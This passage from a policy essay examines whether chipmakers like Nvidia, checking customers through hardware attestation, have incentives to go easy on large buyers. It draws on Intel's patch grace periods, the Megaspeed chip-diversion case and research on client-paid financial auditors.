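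These motives vary by customer because the break-even depends on V, which varies enormously. The table applies the earlier assumptions (p = 0.9, L = 0, F = $5bn) to three customers. The first is a small operator that buys $40m of chips in total. The second is the original example. The third buys as much in a year as Nvidia's largest direct customer would at the October quarter's rate, assuming that customer is a single operator.

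| Customer | V | Leniency pays in a shortage if q is below | Leniency pays in a glut if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small operator | $0.03bn | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Cloud company in the example | $4.5bn | 8% | 65% |
| Buyer of 14% of Nvidia's output | $48.5bn | 87% | Any value |

The chipmaker almost never gains from leniency toward the small operator but nearly always gains from leniency toward the largest buyer, even in a shortage. The shortage figure of s = 0.1 is probably too low for the largest buyer, because waiting customers could not easily absorb a seventh of Nvidia's output. Holding F fixed exaggerates the difference between the two cases, since protecting a giant would cause a bigger scandal than overlooking a minor reseller, and journalists and investigators watch giants more closely. But F would have to grow as fast as V to cancel the difference, and penalties have not kept pace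 with Nvidia's sales.

Large customers can also fight back. They have lawyers and access to officials, and the biggest design their own AI chips, so they can move some of their spending. Nvidia has reason to resent them as competitors, but stronger reason not to provoke them. A small operator in a shortage has no other supplier to turn to. Nvidia loses little by failing it, and doing so helps show BIS that the checks have real consequences. A chipmaker could therefore be too lenient with its most important customers and too strict with its least important ones while its overall failure rate looked normal.

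Nvidia's current rules fall more heavily on smaller companies. The requirement to run Fleet Intelligence applies to non-US neoclouds but not to the American hyperscalers that provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia has also warned neoclouds to keep Chinese clients to no more than 49%, according to Tom's Hardware. There is good reason to start with these companies, because the diversion that worries Washington happens mostly abroad and through lesser-known firms. But a chipmaker protecting its largest accounts would draw much the same line, so the rule's scope doesn't show whether Nvidia meant to prevent diversion or to protect those accounts.

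## Where could leniency enter an appraisal?

The cryptographic part of the check leaves a chipmaker no room for favour, whatever its motives. The items Nvidia lists in a GPU verdict include whether the report's signature verifies, whether the nonce matches and whether measurements such as firmware hashes match their published values, and each of these has only two possible answers. To change one for a favoured customer, Nvidia would have to run different software for that customer or lie outright, and an outsider who repeated the arithmetic could prove that the result was wrong.

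But people at the chipmaker choose what goes into the arithmetic and what happens after it. They decide which firmware values to publish, when to withdraw a certificate, and what to do about a chip that fails or stops reporting. Nearly all of these decisions have a good technical reason for some latitude, so it is hard to tell a lenient decision from a sensible one.

Much of the evidence comes from Intel, which publishes the dates from which unpatched processors no longer pass checks against its verification data. Nvidia does not appear to publish a comparable schedule.

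### Which firmware versions stay approved

A verifier compares a GPU with the manifest for the version that the GPU reports, which need not be the newest. An old version can therefore pass as long as Nvidia still supplies its manifest and the certificate behind that manifest remains valid. The verdict includes the version number but does not show whether that version is out of date or has known flaws. By contrast, according to Intel's *Platform TCB*, Intel's verifier labels a machine that lacks the latest fixes "OutOfDate" and lists the relevant security advisories.

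Nvidia has a legitimate reason to keep old firmware versions on the list. Operators test new firmware before they install it across a data centre, so if Nvidia withdrew each version on the day it released the next, healthy machines everywhere would fail appraisal. It also has a self-interested reason, because every withdrawal produces failures among its own customers. Nvidia runs a public service, described on an IETF wiki, that names each manifest by product and version, so outsiders can see that an old version is still listed but not why Nvidia kept it.

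Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws, and it can no longer get a positive result under the newest verification data. This is sensible, because Intel can't vouch for a chip it no longer examines. But free updates end earlier, and Intel may then offer further servicing for a fee. An owner who doesn't pay gets no more fixes, so the machine is likely to stop passing sooner. This means Intel, which sets the standard, can also charge owners for help in meeting it.

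### How soon a flawed version stops passing

Intel's SGX and TDX technologies protect data inside a running machine, and customers use attestation to check whether the machine has the security fixes this protection needs. After a flaw becomes known, Intel publishes a fix and new data that lets verifiers distinguish fixed machines from unfixed ones. Intel calls this process trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, after the set of components that must work properly for the protection to hold. Unfixed machines keep passing attestation until verifiers use the new data.

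The best outside study is *SoK*, in which van Schaik, Seto and colleagues survey attacks on SGX and how quickly Intel and computer makers responded. It covers a group of flaws that Intel disclosed on 9 August 2022. Two months later, affected machines still had the status "TRUSTED". Intel planned to change that by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. When the researchers told Intel their results, it moved the date for some platforms to 29 November 2022, 112 days after disclosure, although popular servers and desktops followed only in January. Since Intel could move faster under pressure, at least part of the planned delay was a choice.

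Intel announced another delay that year. It had planned to start enforcing a set of updates on 19 July 2022 but deferred this to a date it hoped would be no later than 18 April 2023, citing "partner feedback" and functional problems with some products. The functional problems were real. In *Unexpected EPID-based Attestation response for some products*, an Intel moderator, Sahira_Intel, reported that developers who followed all the current guidance could still get a "configuration needed" result. Strict enforcement in July could therefore have penalised people who had done everything right. In its notice, Intel didn't name the partners or say what they had asked for, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to engineering and how much to commercial pressure.

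Since then the default delay has grown. In August 2023 Intel said that new data would normally become available six to eight weeks after disclosure. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) traces the increase from there to one year. Beekman works for Fortanix, a security company whose products check these attestations, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the dates Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives for later flaws confirm the one-year delay.

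| Flaws disclosed | Default check begins to require the fix | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 (older attestation service) | 29 November 2022 for some platforms, January 2023 for others | 112 days or more |
| Normal practice in August 2023 | No single date | 6 to 8 weeks |
| 12 March 2024 | By September 2024 | Up to 6 months |
| 12 November 2024 | November 2025 | 12 months |
| 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | 12 months |
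| 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 12 months |
| 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 12 months |

Because Intel discloses new flaws every few months, these one-year periods overlap. In April 2026, a machine could have lacked the fixes from May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026 and still counted as up to date under the default.

*Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, by Scott_R_Intel, says that customers who want a stricter appraisal can choose the "early" setting to get new data as soon as it is published, an option meant to give them more choice. But the default setting, "standard", is twelve months behind, so customers who don't change it get a more lenient appraisal.

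Some delay is unavoidable because SGX fixes often have to reach machines through the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, and each manufacturer has to test and release its own update. Van Schaik and colleagues collected the BIOS updates they could find from six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six SGX flaws. The manufacturers' median delays ranged from 25 days for HP to 125 for Lenovo, with a median of 52. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every product that could get a fix had one by the end of the survey. The owner then has to install the update, usually by hand.

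On those figures, failing every machine on the day of disclosure would be unreasonable, and allowing six to eight weeks would be about right for a prompt owner. Twelve months is seven times the median of 52 days. Large cloud companies need extra time to test and install updates, which the survey did not measure, but a year is hard to justify on engineering grounds alone.

A compromised key can be harder to fix than flawed firmware, because the key may be built into the chip. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose GPU certificate has been revoked stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. Nvidia therefore has good reason to be certain before it revokes a batch of certificates. It also has a selfish reason to wait, since the owners may expect Nvidia to pay for the replacements.

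### Judging one's own product

Self-review could lead to leniency because a strict verdict can amount to an admission that the chipmaker made a mistake. If thousands of GPUs fail appraisal because of a firmware flaw, the fault is Nvidia's, not the operator's. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company as both the endorser and the supplier of the correct measurements for its networking products.

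In the cases above, Intel published the flaws, gave them advisory numbers and released fixes, so its record doesn't quite fit the simplest version of this worry. It admitted the flaws promptly but delayed the consequences for its customers, which looks more like protecting their business than hiding its own mistakes. The motives overlap, though, because customers whose machines suddenly fail will blame Intel. A schedule of disclosed flaws also can't show whether a company delayed disclosing them.

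Intel has also erred towards strictness. In May 2025 it published data that required a more burdensome update than some processors needed. Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, called this "over-enforcing" and announced a correction for early August. The mistake lasted about twelve weeks and caused false failures only for the most careful customers, who had chosen the newest data.

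### Warnings instead of failures

A verifier can also give a result between a pass and a failure. Intel has six statuses, including "UpToDate" and "OutOfDate". Three others mean that a machine has the latest fixes but needs a settings change, a change to the customer's own software, or both. The sixth means that a machine is out of date and also needs a settings change.

Intel's cloud verifier applies new data immediately, then lets customers decide which statuses to accept. One sample policy in its documentation treats four of the six statuses as up to date. The policy also accepts an out-of-date machine if the date attached to the machine's level of fixes is less than seven months old. Customers can write a stricter policy, but people often copy examples.

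The legitimate reason for tolerance is that an immediate "out of date" result could, as Intel puts it, deny service to a large share of a company's users. A chipmaker also has a self-interested reason to favor warnings, because it can truthfully say that it reported a problem while its customer keeps operating.

Nvidia's version is the warning that comes with a certificate "hold". A hold is useful while Nvidia investigates whether a key has leaked, because Nvidia can lift it if the suspicion proves wrong. Nvidia's list of items doesn't give the rule that combines them into the overall true or false result, so the list doesn't show whether a held certificate means a failure. If Nvidia decides that it doesn't, Nvidia could also use a hold to spare a customer a failure for as long as it chose.

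### A flaw in 30% of a fleet

Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators, and 3,000 of them have a flaw that lets someone who controls the server make a chip report firmware it isn't running. The chipmaker releases a fix on the day it discloses the flaw. The operator can test and update 50 chips a day, so fixing all 3,000 takes 60 days. Each chip earns $60 a day, and a chip that fails the check has to stop work. These numbers are illustrative.

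With no grace period, all 3,000 chips fail on the first day and wait an average of 30 days for the fix. At $60 per chip per day, the operator loses $5.4m, though the real loss might be smaller because idle machines are easier to update. With a 90-day grace period, an operator that starts at once finishes a month early and loses almost nothing.

The regulator's exposure is the time during which flawed chips can pass, measured in chip-days. If the operator updates its 3,000 chips at a steady rate over 60 days, the total is 3,000 × 60 ÷ 2, or 90,000 chip-days. A 365-day grace period doesn't change that total if the operator still finishes in 60 days, but the operator has little reason to hurry. If it spreads the work evenly over the year, the total is 547,500 chip-days, about six times as many.

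| Grace period | Operator | Chipmaker | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | Loses $5.4m through no fault of its own | Faces an angry customer and perhaps a claim for the loss | Gets no false passes from flawed chips, but 3,000 failures at once |
| 90 days | Loses almost nothing if it starts promptly | Has to support a fast update | Has 90,000 doubtful chip-days, then a short list of late chips |
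| 365 days | Can update whenever convenient | Hears few complaints, but looks worse if somebody exploits the flaw | Has up to 547,500 doubtful chip-days |

A 90-day grace period can give a regulator a better list of suspects, provided that it treats reports from unfixed chips as doubtful in the meantime. Suppose the operator has secretly moved 20 chips and used the flaw to hide it. On the first day, those 20 are among 3,000 chips that fail, nearly all for innocent reasons. After 90 days, an honest operator has fixed its machines, so any chip that still fails deserves attention. A year-long grace period would give a smuggler time to sell the chips before anyone looks.

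The operator and the regulator could probably both accept 90 days. The chipmaker has the most to gain from 365 days, so if it insists on a year, it should have to explain why its customers can't update sooner.

If no firmware update can fix the flaw, the amounts are much larger. At $30,000 a chip, replacing 3,000 chips would cost $90m. A chipmaker that has to replace them under warranty would prefer a grace period long enough for the chips to become obsolete. If the operator has to buy the replacements, the chipmaker could gain from revoking the old ones immediately.

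### Missing evidence and doubtful locations

A smuggler doesn't need to forge a chip's reports if nobody reacts when they stop. If half a percent of a 10,000-chip fleet is offline on a given day because of repairs or network trouble, 50 chips will fail to report. Treating each of these as a violation would lead to many false accusations, but if the chipmaker accepts "maintenance" as an explanation without proof, a smuggled chip can go undetected. The chipmaker also has an incentive not to ask for proof, because asking annoys a customer who is probably telling the truth.

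In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for parties that refuse to cooperate. A checker could presume that the refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules could make the refusal itself a violation. The presumption works best when the chip's owner clearly could have answered. It is harder to apply when a router has broken, and the rule would have to set a deadline after which silence counts as refusal. Whoever sets or extends that deadline could be lenient.

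Nvidia's result format is strict about individual certificates and classes any of unknown status as invalid. Old evidence is more of a problem. Nvidia's online service gives the current status of a certificate, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, but some data centres have no internet connection. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-site system for them that stores copies of the reference manifests and certificate statuses. If Nvidia revokes a certificate today, a stored copy could still show it as good until the site refreshes it, so someone has to decide how old a copy can be. Intel's verification data commonly expires after 30 days, but Intel can extend that date, and its software lets a verifier accept expired data.

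Location checks need a similar limit. Light in fibre takes about 26 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hong Kong and back. If a chip is supposed to be in Singapore, a 10-millisecond limit on the round trip to a server there rules out Hong Kong, while a 40-millisecond limit does not. On a congested network, a chip that is in Singapore might take 40 milliseconds to reply, and its operator would reasonably complain about a limit of 10. But a wide limit also saves the chipmaker awkward conversations with customers. Even if the limit were published, Nvidia would still decide how many slow replies in a row should prompt an inquiry.

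### Fault or violation

When a check fails, someone has to decide whether to open a support ticket or an investigation. Most failures probably have a mundane cause. For example, in the Intel forum post *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery*, a customer called CLauverjat described a Dell server that still failed as out of date after the team followed the update procedure. An investigator who treated every such failure as tampering would waste most of their time.

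The chipmaker has a commercial reason to prefer "fault". Support staff can close the ticket without anyone making an adverse finding, so the chipmaker keeps the customer and avoids learning something that could make its later sales unlawful. If a machine fails in March and reinstalling the driver makes it pass in April, the ticket looks like a success even if someone altered the firmware in between.

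This decision would be easier to review if the verdict gave more detail. The first version of Nvidia's remote result could list each measurement that failed to match, with the expected value and the one found. The two later versions list only whether the comparison succeeded. They are more detailed in other ways, and the newest describes each certificate more fully, but a regulator who receives only the final token has less information for distinguishing a mismatched driver from deliberate tampering.

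### Threats declared out of scope

Every security product has a threat model, a statement of which attackers it is meant to resist. People with physical access to a machine have broken Intel's attestation. Intel responded that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it had stated this limit from the start. The limit makes sense for the product's usual customer, such as a bank that rents a cloud server and trusts the cloud company to guard the building.

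Declaring physical attacks out of scope makes much less sense for export control than for a bank, because the suspect may own the building that houses the chips. The exclusion does the bank little harm, but it could leave the regulator's main adversary out of the check. It also suits the chipmaker, which then doesn't have to fix the flaw or fail any customers over it.

Some exclusions are easy to miss. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU's attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver, the software the server's operating system uses to control the GPU. Somebody replied that the GPU signs measurements of the firmware loaded onto it and that Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. Participants concluded that attestation of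 the server's main processor would have to cover the driver.

That is a reasonable division of labour in confidential computing, where the processor is attested as well. But Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs on machines outside that mode, where the driver may go unchecked. A regulator who saw "driver measurements: success" could easily think the driver had been checked.

### Whether to tell the regulator

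Even after a chipmaker concludes that something is wrong, it may not have to report it immediately, and there are fair reasons to wait. An early report based on a bad location estimate could harm an innocent company. If 1% of a 10,000-chip fleet behaves oddly each week, reporting all 100 cases would overwhelm the regulator with false alarms. So a chipmaker might decide to report only confirmed violations.

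But the chipmaker also decides what counts as confirmation and how much effort to put into it. If it reports only confirmed violations and would rather not report a large customer, it can put off the report indefinitely by asking for one more document or waiting for one more location reading. Each delay will look like diligence.

### Published leniency and private leniency

A published one-year grace period is lenient to everyone, and outsiders can challenge it. Beekman could criticise Intel's grace period because the dates were public, and van Schaik and colleagues could compare Intel's promised date with the status machines received. Nothing in Intel's schedules suggests that it favoured one customer over another.

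Private leniency happens in individual cases. Suppose a chipmaker's written policy gives operators "reasonable time" to explain a silent chip. Its staff give a major customer 60 days and a small customer 5 days, then record both cases as network faults. The chipmaker has followed its policy in both cases, and nobody could detect the unequal treatment from the policy or the overall failure rate.

Even when a rule is published, outsiders may still be unable to see how it was applied in a particular case. Intel's 2023 timetable of six to eight weeks applied unless Intel deferred publication. Beekman writes that until April 2025, a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate couldn't tell which of several valid versions of the data it had received. A cloud company could use an older version and delay a fix without its customer being able to tell.

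Written rules can fall behind practice too. Under Nvidia's newest list, only GPUs from two older generations, Ampere and Hopper, pass the check on a GPU's design, although Nvidia's service also handles Blackwell. The list is probably just out of date, but outsiders can't use it to work out exactly which rule the service applies.

Outsiders can track approved firmware versions and certificate revocations fairly well, because Nvidia publishes both. Its decisions about unresponsive chips, slow replies, support tickets and reports to the regulator may leave records only at Nvidia and with the customer concerned, and that customer has no reason to complain about leniency.

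## What happened when Nvidia checked Megaspeed?

Nvidia has already had to judge the compliance of a large customer, Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia accelerators for data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies this, and as of early December 2026 no court had found that it did so. Nvidia checked by visiting sites and counting hardware, not by remote attestation.

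The Megaspeed case is the closest real test of a chipmaker judging a large customer. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed, sent the results to BIS and told the public it had found nothing wrong. Months before that statement, Nvidia had privately put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to.

### From the first purchases to the Senate hearing

The government's dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. MeriTalk and the Hindustan Times (*New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*) reported the statement.

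- In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buy about $2bn of Nvidia chips over the following year, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, who cites a New York Times investigation. The Commerce Department opened its own investigation the same year.
- In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
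- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.
- In October 2025, after the New York Times reported the investigation, Nvidia said publicly that repeat visits had confirmed that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud like many others.
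- In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that all the hardware was where it should be. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in a Bloomberg interview that the company had found "no diversion".
- On 17 November 2026 the two departments published their joint statement, which revealed the "no sell" listing of June 2025.
- On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to export controlled goods to them now needs a licence, which the department will probably refuse.
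- On 3 December 2026 Huang testified about Megaspeed to the Senate Banking Committee.

### What Nvidia counted

The fullest account of the visits is The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg story from November 2026. Nvidia said it had inspected 12 facilities, owned by eight companies in three countries, and it sent BIS an inventory. But Bloomberg compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and found that the figures left out 50,000 chips, worth billions of dollars, that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners.

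When Bloomberg pressed Nvidia about the gap in December 2025, the company said it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It wouldn't say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data-centre companies on Nvidia's list told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

An undercount doesn't prove diversion, since Nvidia often sells through server makers and its records may not show who ended up with a chip. But an inspector who starts with an incomplete list can find every chip on it and still miss thousands. Nvidia drew up the list, inspected the sites and reported the result, so nobody else could notice the gap until journalists looked at customs data.

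The word "small" is also hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's contracts. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a rewrite of a Reuters report, describes 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. One was a $1.52bn order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Some entries are deposits or amendments to earlier deals, so the $13.3bn total may overstate what Megaspeed received.

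The same documents do not show any hardware reaching China, and they suggest a possible innocent reason for Megaspeed's large purchases. Several of the largest deals were with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, for computing power from chips in data centres outside China. Until the US tightened its rules in November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent such chips without breaking export law. Megaspeed could therefore have had very large Chinese customers without sending any chips to China.

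### A private stop and a public reassurance

In his testimony, Huang explained why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. He said the chips usually arrive inside computers, which data centres may leave boxed for weeks or months before setting them up, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia tried to investigate the shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of its attempts. "We got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the list.

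If that is right, Megaspeed had resisted inspection by June 2025, four months before Nvidia publicly described it as an ordinary small cloud business. But Huang's account is second-hand, since he testified that he learned the details of Teter's decision only that week, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

Teter has reportedly given a different reason. A person familiar with the call told Bloomberg that Teter told a White House official around August 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about one of its executives. But that publicity began in October 2025, after the listing. The two accounts might describe separate decisions, with Nvidia restricting sales in June and cutting its remaining ties later.

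Trade records partly support this. In November 2025, five months after the listing, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors into Malaysia, worth about $787m. These were the most advanced AI chips on the market, so they probably hadn't been in a warehouse since before June. A server maker may have been filling an old order, or the list may not have applied to sales through Nvidia's partners. Nvidia also told Bloomberg that month that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off, and was told it did not. A year later Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status that Nvidia generally withdraws when it stops doing business with a company.

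John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told reporters that he still didn't understand why Huang said Megaspeed had done nothing wrong when Nvidia had never taken it off the list (CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*). Huang's statement and the listing can be consistent, because a supplier can drop a customer it merely distrusts but needs much more evidence to accuse it of smuggling. It is harder to explain why Nvidia reassured the public about a customer it distrusted.

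### Possible explanations

Part of the answer may be that site visits can't show much. An inspector can confirm that racks are running, but not that they hold everything the customer bought or that they will still be there next month. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed Blackwell chips in data centres in permitted countries, waited for server companies to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such phantom data centres and that the idea seemed far-fetched, but it would follow up any tip.

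So Nvidia may honestly have found nothing. If so, its October statement holds up fairly well, because visits can show that a company runs a commercial cloud, even if "small" was misleading. The November statement claimed much more. Nvidia needed a complete list of Megaspeed's hardware to know that all of it was where it should be, and its list was 50,000 chips short. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang about his "no diversion" remark, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) also described this as what he had believed, and said that Nvidia was still investigating. Nvidia could accurately have said in 2025 that it had found no diversion in the places it was allowed to inspect, but that would have been far less reassuring.

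Nvidia also had legal reasons not to announce the listing publicly. Doing so could have warned a suspect during an investigation, and Megaspeed might have sued. But those reasons don't explain why Nvidia chose to vouch for Megaspeed, since it could have declined to discuss a customer under investigation, as companies often do.

The people who spoke for Nvidia may not have known what its lawyers had decided. Huang said he learned of the listing "sometime later" and couldn't recall when. He reportedly told House members that Teter was in charge of compliance, but according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Teter told them that nobody really was (Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*). If they didn't know what the lawyers had decided, nobody set out to mislead anyone, but a regulator still couldn't have relied on what Nvidia said.

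The remaining explanation is leniency, and the earlier payoff model suggests what form it might have taken. If all $2bn of Megaspeed's planned purchases reached Nvidia as revenue at a 75% gross margin, V would be $1.5bn. In a shortage, with the same assumptions as before, losing those sales would cost Nvidia only about $0.14bn, so leniency would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 3%. But if an official finding of diversion created an expected liability of $0.5bn for earlier sales, the break-even would rise to about 13%, because most of the cost would then come from the finding rather than the lost customer. A company with those incentives would do best to quietly stop selling to the customer and avoid concluding anything about the chips it had already sold, which is roughly what Nvidia did. That doesn't prove that anyone at Nvidia reasoned this way, since an honest company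 with weak evidence could have done the same.

Bloomberg's account of Nvidia's dealings with BIS gives more reason for concern. In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, to ask whether the bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. Over the following weeks, BIS staff were told to send any requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. Bloomberg's sources said this arrangement was unique to Nvidia. It is unclear whether Teter asked for such an arrangement, and BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement.

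Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Nvidia also applied in April 2026 for a licence to sell more than 40,000 H200 chips to a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed. Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in all their applications for such sales. This may be because companies only apply when they think the risk is low, but a rating that never varies doesn't help a regulator distinguish between buyers.

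Associated Press also reported that Huang acknowledged an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive, which he hadn't disclosed to Nvidia's board and which would be a personal conflict of interest on top of the commercial one.

The limits of site visits explain what happened in October reasonably well, but they don't explain why Nvidia gave an unqualified assurance in November about a customer that, by Huang's account, had kept it away from some of the boxes. The public record doesn't yet show whether Nvidia's spokespeople knew about the listing when they reassured the public.

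### Megaspeed's answer

Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with US export controls. It told Bloomberg that the US government had not answered its attempts to discuss the investigation. In a November 2026 statement, it said that press claims about its operations lacked verifiable evidence and that it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation, according to Mediafax's *Compania Megaspeed, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*.

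Megaspeed's main evidence is an official inquiry in Singapore into alleged chip diversion, which it says ended earlier in 2026 with no adverse action. But on 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law and was trying to establish who had ultimately used the chips (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Both statements could be true if there was more than one inquiry. Even if Singapore cleared Megaspeed, that wouldn't settle whether the company had broken US export controls, which Singapore doesn't enforce.

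The Entity List decision doesn't settle it either. The Commerce Department can list a company when it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company poses a significant risk. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. Huang told senators that Nvidia hadn't developed proof against Megaspeed. He accepted that others were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed "our customer's customer's customer" (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify on 17 December.

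### Asking server makers to check their own buyers

Nvidia had tried a different kind of check in 2024, when it asked Supermicro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to spot-check their own customers in Southeast Asia. It did so after the Commerce Department asked it to find out how its products were reaching China, The Information reported that December.

This moved the check closer to the buyer but didn't remove the conflict of interest, because Supermicro and Dell also earn money from the companies they were asked to inspect. They have less to lose than Nvidia if Washington tightens the rules on Nvidia's chips. They also know more about who bought which server, which Nvidia's count at Megaspeed didn't show.

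Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had got past Supermicro's inspections. Some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers they no longer had and put them on other servers before the inspectors came. One smuggler changed the serial number in the server's software. The smugglers may be exaggerating, but copying a label is easy, and an inspector who checks labels against a list would have no reason to suspect anything.

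In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with running a $2.5bn scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He had worked in business development and sat on Supermicro's board, and he has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reports that the case did not name Supermicro or any of its other executives. The charges don't show that he interfered with the spot checks. But if the charges are true, Nvidia had delegated part of its checking to a company where a director was smuggling the products it was supposed to trace.

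### What attestation would have changed

Remote attestation would have exposed the copied labels, because a substitute server can't produce the cryptographic signature of a chip that is already in China.

Attestation would also have made it harder to dismantle a data centre after an inspection. If inspectors visit in March and again in September, chips can disappear unnoticed in the six months between. If each chip reports daily, its reports stop when somebody unplugs it, so an investigator knows roughly what date to start looking from, even if the operator blames repairs.

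Attestation would have helped less with the 50,000 missing chips. It shows which chips are responding, but to find the ones that aren't, Nvidia has to know which chips the customer bought. If Nvidia didn't know that a server maker had sold 50,000 chips to Megaspeed, it wouldn't have expected reports from those chips, so the lack of reports would have looked normal. Nvidia would have needed the server makers' delivery records, matched to each chip's identifier.

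Shilov reports that Megaspeed began by buying chips such as the H100, which Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest. Any chips that Chinese companies were renting from Megaspeed in Malaysia would have passed Fleet Intelligence's checks.

Chips still in their boxes are the hardest case, because a chip without power can't sign a report. Nvidia's service receives no reports from a boxed accelerator in a Malaysian warehouse or from a smuggled one that nobody has connected to the service. If operators commonly leave computers in boxes for months, a smuggled chip's missing reports won't look suspicious for months. A rule could require the operator to connect each chip within, say, 60 days of delivery, with extensions for construction delays or power shortages.

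Until then, an inspector has to open boxes, but not all of them. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 boxed servers, and 50 of the boxes are empty or contain something else. If the inspector picks 60 boxes at random, the chance of finding at least one bad box is about 95%. If the customer picks the 60, the inspection shows almost nothing. The inspector could also power up the selected servers and attest their chips on the spot, which would catch old hardware in a new box. If Megaspeed had let Nvidia choose boxes at random, its reluctance to open every box would have mattered much less. But if it kept certain boxes off limits, as Huang's testimony suggests, Nvidia couldn't vouch for what was inside them, with or without attestation.

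## What do studies of client-paid auditors show?

Companies have chosen and paid their own auditors for about a century, so financial auditing offers much more evidence than a single case can about how often a checker goes easy on a customer it depends on. Economists have compared the fees and accounts of thousands of companies, and psychologists have run experiments with working auditors. In one Indian state, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effect.

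### How a company gets its auditor

American law requires every publicly traded company to pay an outside auditor to review its accounts. Congress introduced the requirement after the stock market crash of 1929. The auditor issues an opinion on whether the accounts follow accepted accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year.

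An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence affects its opinion, and independent in appearance if a sensible outsider would believe this. An auditor can have one kind of independence without the other. One whose sister works for the client might still judge the accounts fairly, and one with no visible ties might approve inaccurate accounts to keep the fee. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a test of independence in appearance, which an auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't be impartial.

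Regulators can see ties more easily than motives, so their rules tend to focus on appearance. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, complain that the profession has often responded to crises with cosmetic changes, such as new committees, instead of firmer standards and discipline. Nvidia would probably fail the SEC's independence test if it judged its own customers, even if its verdicts were accurate. The studies below are about whether checkers with such ties are also less accurate.

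### Enron and the law that followed

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25m for the audit and, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported, another $27m for consulting.

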